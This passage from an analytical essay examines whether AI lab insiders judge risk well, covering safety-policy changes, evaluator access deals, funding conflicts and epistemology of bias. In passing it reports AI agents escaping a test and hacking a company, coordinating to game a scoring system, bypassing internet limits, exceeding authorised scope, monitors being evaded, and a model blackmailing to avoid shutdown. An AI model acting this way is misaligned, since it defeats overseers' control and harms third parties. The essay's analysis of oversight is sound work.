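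Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that federal law should override state law only in return for a stronger national standard, and promised to revise the text. This did not satisfy thezvi, who responded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On 30 November Amodei published a new proposal that would let states pass stricter rules than the federal minimum and keep companies liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The change may have come from conviction, criticism by former allies, or both.

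### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to hold back more capable models until it had stronger safeguards for them. Other leading companies soon wrote their own policies, which is some evidence for Amodei's "race to the top."

A promise like this is a credible signal only if it is hard to break, and Anthropic could amend its policy at any time. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson for the company called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

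The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic now intends to publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a safety roadmap. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get chances to veto big advances in capability. The company also separates what it would do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do. thezvi objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

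No incident forced this revision, and it spared Anthropic a possible future cost. A week earlier, Amodei had admitted in an interview that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). A company that cared only about profit would have dropped the pledge, but so might one that cared about safety, if its leaders believed that rivals would carry on and that pausing alone would achieve little. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which fits that reasoning.

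### Six weeks

When Anthropic went public in November, Amodei said that it would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Making that promise cost no money, but eleven days later he announced a delay that did. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were due to follow.

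Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, which makes the delay better evidence than a pause after a hack. But the cost may have been modest, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and using them in its research.

Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using the model in research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The two positions are consistent, because a law would also hold rivals back, so Anthropic would lose less of its lead during a long wait. But the difference roughly shows how long the leaders are so far prepared to wait on their own, which is at least two weeks but less than two months.

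### OpenAI's pauses and its rivals' delays

OpenAI stopped work more visibly in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

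On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

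These pauses slowed OpenAI in a close race, and they may have reduced the risk as much as voluntary ones would have. But they are weak evidence that its leaders put safety ahead of money. A company whose software has just broken into another business expects lawsuits and investigations if it carries on, so it would have reason to stop even if it cared only about its own interests.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. The company shelved a public release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A test result, not a break-in, prompted this decision, and the timing was expensive. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, and in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi noted new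 models from Google and Meta that might increase competition. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident that autumn could have cost OpenAI far more than a missed launch.

There is less evidence about the other companies. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Readers can't judge the significance of the delay without knowing how long Meta waited or what it fixed. A late model also costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI, because Meta has advertising income. Google restricted access to its Gemini 4 Argon model at first, but companies also stage launches when they are short of computing power.

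### METR checks a risk report

Decisions to release a model depend on leaders' judgment that it is safe enough, and METR has checked a few of those judgments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

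Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. But it agreed because by May it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

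So METR thought the insiders were right but had argued badly. Motivated reasoning could explain that, and so could writing in a hurry. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By November, METR's investigators had found that AI was already speeding up the company's research, and their colleague Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy, according to thezvi.

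METR had also agreed with Anthropic in its first such review (METR, 2025), which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In August 2026, three months before it went public, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed the section on this risk in October. In a heading about a METR review that month, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

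METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the terms let Anthropic black out certain kinds of information but don't let it forbid METR to publish.

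These reviews cover specific dangers from specific models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August risk report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company. That section comes closest to addressing the judgment that insiders' work reduces risk, but METR doesn't list it among the sections reviewed.

### The lead behind the sacrifice

The Mythos delay shows why even an expensive sacrifice can't settle whether a company's existence lowers the risk. Amodei measured the sacrifice by the lead Anthropic gave up. But if its rivals were several months behind, Anthropic had created a dangerous hacking tool several months before anyone else.

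Whether that helped depends on what the rivals would have done without Anthropic. If they would have built and sold a similar model in June anyway, Anthropic gave defenders four extra months to prepare. But if competition from Anthropic hurried the rivals, who would otherwise have needed until the following winter, defenders got four months' warning of a danger that arrived at least six months early. The leaders made the same sacrifice and deserve the same credit in both cases, but the company lowered the risk only in the first.

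Stopping AI development would be a much larger sacrifice. In his November post, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He said he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A delay of six weeks or four months doesn't test that promise, because leaders can accept either one while still believing that AI can be built safely.

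## Whether disinterested outsiders exist and judge better

Amodei's promise depends on Anthropic's leaders noticing when they can no longer build AI safely. Critics who don't trust them to notice would rather hear from a disinterested judge. A judge who wants to survive, as everyone does, can still be disinterested, because that wish only gives her a reason to get the answer right. She would also have to know what goes on inside the companies and be free to publish what she thinks. Such a person is hard to find, because people mostly learn about AI companies by working for them, taking their money or asking their permission.

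### Academics

Professors have the technical training and, once they have tenure, little fear of losing their jobs. Many have also worked for technology companies or received funding from them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined the funding and work histories of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those whose funding they could trace, 52 percent had received money directly from a large technology company. The figure rose to 84 percent when they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships. Of the 33 professors who had written about the ethics of AI and whose histories they could trace, all but one had at least one of these ties.

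The 84 percent figure leaves out 119 of the 267 professors because their websites gave too little information. The true figure is 47 percent if none of those 119 had a tie and 91 percent if all of them did. The ties also vary in strength. A professor who spent a summer at Google ten years ago has much less reason to favour Google than an employee with $40 million in Anthropic shares has to favour Anthropic. Abdalla and Abdalla think a professor who needs grants will drift towards questions that companies like to fund, whether or not the companies set out to buy opinions.

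*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked author affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Almost 28 percent of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Fewer than 3 percent came entirely from company staff, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with universities. The field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. The count misses professors who took company grants but listed only their university.

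Even when journals ask authors to declare company ties, they often don't. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half the papers had an author with a company tie recent enough to disclose, but only a fifth of the papers mentioned any tie. The researchers could find no tie for 79 percent of individual authors. But authors who had published six or more of these papers almost always had one, so a reader looking for the most experienced experts would mostly find people with ties to the companies.

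In that study, industry-linked papers were unusually common in research on why users share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users, or funded people who already did. A similar pattern in AI would produce plenty of honest research on making a company's models safer, but very little on whether the company should be building them.

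### Charities and the Anthropic windfall

Nonprofits that judge AI companies usually live on donations, and Anthropic's flotation has created a great many potential donors. In October 2026 the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), this brought the shares set aside for the public good to roughly 20 percent of the total, and about half of the staff were taking part in the donation match. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays estimates by TechCrunch of what some of this may be worth:

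| Source | Estimated value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The share price, taken here as $95 |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Whether staff keep their pledges |
| Company matching | $53 billion | The pledges, and the share price on the day of transfer |

The founders' pledge would add $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Because of the selling restrictions, the staff can't move most of their money until spring 2027.

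Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund's shares can't pay for lobbying or political contributions. The board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares once the valuation has risen by half. UA.News puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share, and the record on 3 December was $122.18. So a charity seeking a grant from the fund has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise.

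Much of the money will probably go to causes such as global health and animal welfare, where the recipients don't assess AI companies. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that AI safety groups would also receive substantial funding, and these groups are small relative to the sums pledged. One percent of the staff pledges and matching would be $760 million. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

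METR refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But money from AI shares can also reach a nonprofit through a foundation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work. Its founders, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally.

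Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks and forecasts AI progress, is an outsider with many financial ties. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists almost $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it keeps part of its savings in semiconductor and AI stocks. It explains that the stocks would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but it also means Epoch profits if AI companies do well. Epoch discloses all these ties, unlike many of the social media researchers, who did not fully disclose theirs.

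Some effective altruists worry that donations from AI company staff will influence who oversees the companies, even if no donor intends it. The donors share an employer, many friends and often advisers. Each gives to the groups that seem sensible to her, and she is likely to see a group that helps Anthropic test its models as sensible and one that wants Anthropic to stop training them as naive.

Suppose the testers and the abolitionists each start with $50 million a year. Donors then increase the testers' funding by 40 percent a year and the abolitionists' by 10 percent. After five years the testers receive $269 million a year and the abolitionists $81 million. The testers' share of the field's money has risen from half to 77 percent, although nobody has threatened a critic or changed their mind. A newcomer who asked what most professionals in the field thought would get an answer that the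 donors had helped to determine.

People who make this argument admit that it could be wrong. Governments and older foundations are putting more money into AI safety. Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves, and some may fund its harshest critics. Grantmakers may also have good rules on conflicts of interest that outsiders haven't seen. One version of the argument includes a prediction that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups calling for binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest. If most of the money comes from outside the industry instead, and evaluators' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the worry was mistaken. Nobody has published a good figure for today's share, so testing the prediction first requires a baseline.

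### Evaluators and government testers

Independent evaluators know more about frontier models than most academics do, and their funding varies. METR takes no pay from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see anything unreleased. It could lose that permission by writing a harsh report, and the permission may matter more to its researchers than a fee would.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view of fees. Apollo generally charges the companies it evaluates because it believes a healthy profession should support itself financially. It refuses any payment that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules address bribery and shareholding, but Apollo still needs repeat business. Standard & Poor's also needed repeat business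 when it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and its ratings rose.

The law may soon make it normal for AI developers to hire their own auditors. Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and the developers will presumably choose and pay the auditors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, heads AVERI, which promotes such audits and endorsed the law. METR's staff include Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI after accusing its economics team of doing advocacy. People like these know what to look for, but some of them also have old friends at the companies or past disputes with them.

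Government institutes don't depend on donors or clients. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with some of the safeguards removed, and let it read some of the models' reasoning. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Its American counterpart found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then combined them with another technique to make an attack that worked about half the time.

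Both agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI could have ended them. Governments also have their own reasons to want AI companies to succeed, including tax revenue and military power. But the British institute has also been willing to criticise evidence of AI's dangers. In July 2025 it criticised the tests that researchers use to see whether models will scheme against their users. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute said many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and compared them with the 1970s studies that overrated apes' sign language. Some of the most alarming evidence about AI was therefore weaker than researchers had suggested, and the institute that pointed this out had no need to alarm or reassure donors.

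### Inside the companies

An outsider with enough access can find things that no one could learn from a released model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on a security test. METR reported more specifically that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the scoring system worked, not at stealing the answers, a difference that matters for preventing another attack.

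Such investigations rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they had been closely involved with METR's report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

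On 12 September Amodei had already pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. Both said the evaluators should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

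Anthropic announced its agreement with METR ten days later. It keeps customers' data, legal advice and the design of the models off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If METR thinks Anthropic has blacked out too much of a report, it can complain in public without revealing what Anthropic hid. OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. The agreements differ widely:

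| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, with no view of the models' design |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests and attempts to break safeguards | Access and publication rights still narrow |
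| Apollo | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though METR proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

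Zvi calls OpenAI's four choices good but says the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. So if an employee told Apollo that executives had ignored a warning, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

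Anthropic's terms for METR are much better, but they don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Yet it pays directly for the work of Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should assess it. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but its managers would still want to keep the partnership.

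Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that banks get teams of examiners, while METR has six people to read what a frontier company produces. That is one evaluator for nearly 900 Anthropic employees. METR can also do no more than publish its findings, while bank examiners answer to a regulator that can punish the bank.

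Other companies have given outsiders access for shorter periods. Between March and June 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Google and Meta, as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. xAI gave METR access and computing resources for other work but was not part of this study.

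In October, a METR employee and a Redwood colleague found new ways to evade the monitors that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. Such findings help outsiders estimate S, the risk that safety work removes, but evaluators inside a company have no better view of the race than its staff do.

### Campaigners, journalists and rivals

Critics of the companies have stakes too. A campaigner who has spent five years warning that Anthropic makes the race more dangerous might begin to suspect that it makes the world safer. Her donors gave money because they believed the warning. Her friends are in the movement, some because she persuaded them to join, and strangers know her only for this opinion. She would lose far less money than an employee with $40 million in shares, but in the experiments, valuations were biased even when the fee was a flat $9.

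Campaigners also have allies to keep. In late 2025 two writers urged AI safety advocates to accept a federal law that overrode state laws in return for rules on frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning partners who cared more about children or jobs. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposed this, partly because advocates would become known for betraying their partners. That may be excellent political advice, but advocates' reputation with their partners is unrelated to how dangerous the companies are. Companies can put pressure on campaigners too. The same article reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than people had realised.

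A campaigner's bias would usually make her judge a company too harshly, so she is most believable when she gives it credit. The same goes for bloggers who criticise the laboratories for a living. When Zvi says that OpenAI picked credible evaluators, readers can give that more weight than his complaints about the terms, which they would expect from him.

Journalists have sources inside AI companies and no duty to defend those companies, but they need stories that people will read. In May 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Most of the coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. Some publishers also have money at stake. The Associated Press has licensed articles to OpenAI, while *The New York Times* is suing it for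 copyright infringement. Like insiders' shares, these interests could influence reporters who never think about them.

Staff at rival companies know more about the race than any of these people, but they gain when a competitor looks reckless. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, when the Campaign for Accountability published research attacking Google, Google questioned the work because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group. The same reasoning gives readers reason to question what Google's grantees write about Google. Rivals are also unlikely to say that nobody should build frontier models, since they build them too.

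### Who has predicted AI better

Unlike most of these people, forecasters have a record that anyone can score, and some are as close to disinterested as anyone in the debate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that brought specialists in AI and other dangers together with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events. Most of the superforecasters had no career in AI to protect.

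One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the median expert 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

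Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On this question the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. One question isn't enough to rank the two groups, but both also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters again did so by more. The superforecasters had no stake in AI, but that didn't make up for knowing less about it.

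The closest comparison with laboratory staff comes from an expert panel that the Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. At the start, the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier companies did. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. The leaders therefore seem to have been nearer the truth, despite having an obvious commercial reason to predict fast progress. The survey found no systematic difference between the panel's industry members and its academics, economists and policy specialists, though "industry" there includes more than the frontier companies.

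The leaders have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but across the software industry it wasn't. Nobody seems to have asked laboratory staff and outsiders the same large set of questions and scored both groups' answers.

Even if insiders won such a contest, we would learn little about whether their work reduces risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert at 3 percent. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates didn't move much closer. When the Institute later scored the short-term questions, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

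Suppose two forecasters correctly predict that the first AI able to design a pandemic virus will appear in March 2028. One thinks it would have appeared then even if Anthropic had never existed, while the other thinks competition from Anthropic brought it forward by a year. They get the same score even though they disagree about A, the risk the company adds.

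## Whether a biased judge has a duty to defer

An insider can't settle a dispute about whether her work reduces risk by checking which forecaster has the better record. Critics may still tell her to defer to an outsider, who usually has less money at stake. They could mean that she should be less confident in her own belief, replace it with an outsider's, or let someone else make the decision.

People often confuse the duty to be less confident with the duty to let someone else decide or the duty to adopt someone else's view, but a person can have one of these duties without the others. A doctor who has been awake for 36 hours should be less sure of his diagnosis even if no colleague has offered a different one. A judge whose brother is on trial hands the case to another judge, but may still believe his brother is innocent. An insider whose confidence that her work reduces risk falls from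 80 percent to 60 percent still disagrees with a critic who says 30 percent, and she still has to decide whether to continue the work.

### Doubting one's own judgment

If an insider owns shares in her company, that is evidence about how well she can judge whether the company speeds up the race, but not about whether it does. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, as distinct from first-order evidence, which is about the race itself.

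Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines drinking a coffee and solving an easy logic puzzle. Experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained a drug that leaves people feeling normal but makes 80 percent of them get almost every such puzzle wrong. He should become much less sure of his answer, even though it is right. A friend who knows about the drug but didn't drink the coffee has no reason to doubt her own answer. Similarly, an insider who owns shares has a reason to doubt her reasoning that a reader without shares doesn't have.

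An insider who accepts that she may be biased has to use the same mind to judge how biased she is. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, asks how far the legal maxim that nobody should judge their own case applies to belief. He thinks people often have to judge themselves, but that they can do so without arguing in a circle. A sleepless doctor can't dismiss the worry about his fatigue by saying that the patient's chart supports the dose he chose, because fatigue may have made him misread the chart. Similarly, an insider can't argue that she must be judging well because the evidence shows that her company lowers the risk. She has to assess her reliability without assuming that the reasoning in doubt was correct.

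An insider may still appeal to facts about her reasoning that don't assume her conclusion is right. If she published her views before she joined her company, as Joe Carlsmith did, and they haven't changed since, she has some reason to think that working there didn't produce them. If she has read incident reports that a critic hasn't seen, she can discount his opinion of the safety work because he lacks that evidence.

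Having an answer to the critics' arguments is another common reason for an insider to trust her own view, but it is a weaker reason than it feels. Christensen discusses a similar case, taken from Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, about a maths exam with decoys, which are wrong answers that look right at first. A student who thinks he has spotted a decoy that fooled an equally able friend can reasonably trust himself. Christensen then alters the exam so that half the trick questions have correct answers that look like decoys. The student still feels that he has seen through a trap, but the feeling is no longer evidence of who is right. An employee whose colleagues have an answer to every criticism is in a similar position, because she would feel that she had seen through the objections whether or not they were sound.

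### From 80 percent to 60

Suppose an insider is 80 percent confident that her work lowers the risk. She then learns that people with stakes like hers are right only 60 percent of the time when they feel that sure. (Nobody has such a figure. It would have to come from similar judgments that later events had settled.)

Christensen's reasoning implies that her confidence should fall to about 60 percent. In his closest example, a person works out that 2.5 × (9 − 3) is 15, then learns that he had taken a drug that makes him get only a fifth of such answers right. The person's confidence should fall to around 20 percent, even though 15 is correct.

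The record already describes people who feel 80 percent sure, so the insider would count that feeling twice if she averaged her own 80 percent with the record's 60 to get 70. She could stay above 60 if she had a separate reason to think she is more reliable than others with the same stakes. Most people believe that about themselves, so she would need something better than a hunch.

Whether the lower figure should change her decision depends on how much harm she does if she is wrong. Let p be her confidence, b the amount by which she lowers the risk if she is right, and h the amount by which she raises it if she is wrong. Compared with leaving, staying lowers the expected risk if

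p > h ÷ (b + h)

Suppose she lowers the risk by one thousandth of a percentage point if she is right and raises it by two thousandths if she is wrong. To justify staying, she needs to be more than 67 percent confident that she is right. With about 8 billion people alive, staying saves an expected 32,000 lives if she is 80 percent confident and loses an expected 16,000 if she is 60 percent confident. So if learning about the record lowers her confidence from 80 to 60 percent, she should leave, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

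If the possible harm and benefit were equal, she would need only 50 percent confidence and should stay whether hers is 80 percent or 60. A fall from 80 percent to 60 changes the decision only if the possible harm is between 1.5 and 4 times the possible benefit. She also has to estimate the harm and benefit herself, and the bias she carefully removed from her confidence could affect those estimates. If she agrees with Jacob Coxon that this work calls for extraordinarily high confidence, 80 percent was already too low.

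### Whether a stake is reason enough for doubt

An insider could object that everyone's beliefs have causes unrelated to the truth. Where people grew up and who taught them affect most of what they think about politics and religion. If every such influence were a reason for doubt, nobody could be confident of much.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, distinguishes possible error from probable error. She imagines people who read data on pet therapy for elderly patients and conclude that it works. The experimenters then tell them that half the group had first watched a video with subliminal cues that made them misread the data. Each person now has about a one in two chance of having misread it, and can't dismiss the worry by saying that pet therapy does work. Somebody might also have secretly primed the experimenters, but they have no evidence of this and needn't worry.

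Vavova concludes that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that they must revise unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable, because nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once. An insider therefore doesn't have to prove herself unbiased before trusting her own judgment.

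Without research on how stakes affect judgment, her owning shares would show little more than that she might be wrong. The experiments on auditors, law students and forensic experts make error more probable, because people who had taken a side erred in a predictable direction. But she can't learn from them how often people in her position are right. If she thinks people like her are equally likely to be right 50 percent or 80 percent of the time, she should be 65 percent confident in her judgment, which narrowly favors leaving in the example above.

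Vavova's main real-life example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it after hearing the same arguments. He had chosen Oxford largely on a whim and thought Harvard just as good, so he had reason to suspect his own view. The same reasoning applies to an AI researcher who chose Anthropic over an offer from OpenAI. If she would now be defending OpenAI had she taken its offer, and had no good reason at the time to think either company's staff better placed to judge, she should be less confident in her defence of Anthropic.

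Cohen could have kept his view if he had known, for example, that Harvard's students were more influenced by a charismatic teacher. An Anthropic employee can likewise point out that, until May 2024, the threat of losing equity discouraged people who left OpenAI from criticising it. This gives her a reason to think that OpenAI's staff heard less dissent, without assuming anything about which company lowers the risk. But it helps her only when she compares herself with OpenAI's staff, and both groups could still be too favourable to their employers.

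Sometimes the worry is real but too vague to justify giving up a belief. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) calls these "gray cases" and argues that they can still give people a reason to investigate. An insider could start by writing out the best case against her own company, as the business students did when they listed the weaknesses in their own side's case.

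### Staying with the evidence

Other philosophers think this approach pays too little attention to the first-order evidence. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two equally able people who study the same evidence. One is 80 percent confident of a hypothesis and the other 20 percent. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which both should move to 50 percent. Kelly objects that the evidence may have supported 20 percent from the start. In that case one person read it well and the other badly, and it seems wrong to demand the same correction from both. He accepts that even the person who read the evidence well should probably move a little.

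Kelly's objection is a particular problem for people who mostly talk to colleagues. In another of his examples, the evidence justifies only 30 percent confidence in a hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 70 and 90 percent. They compare estimates, split the difference and settle on 80. The equal weight view implies that 80 percent is now reasonable for both, although both misread the evidence. Two Anthropic employees who check their views only against each other's could become sure of themselves in the same way.

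Christensen replies that first-order evidence doesn't always determine what someone should believe, even when it is conclusive. He compares the drugged person with a student taking a multiple-choice test on which the examiners randomly assigned the right answers to five letters. Before reading the question, the student should give each letter a 20 percent chance. Once he has worked out that the answer is 15, he can disregard the 20 percent. The drugged person does the same sum and has the same 20 percent figure, but he can't disregard it, because the drug gives him reason to doubt his working, and more of the same working can't remove that doubt.

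There may be no single right response. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014) that correct rules of belief can conflict in such cases, so that a person ought both to believe something and to suspend judgment about it. If so, an insider who had read the evidence perfectly would break a rule whatever she did.

Kelly is probably right that good reasoning should count for something, but his view is hard for a biased insider to apply. She would have to know whether she had read the evidence well, and a biased reading feels much like a good one. If her argument is strong, she can publish it for people without her stake to check, and see whether it persuades them.

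### Adopting an outsider's belief

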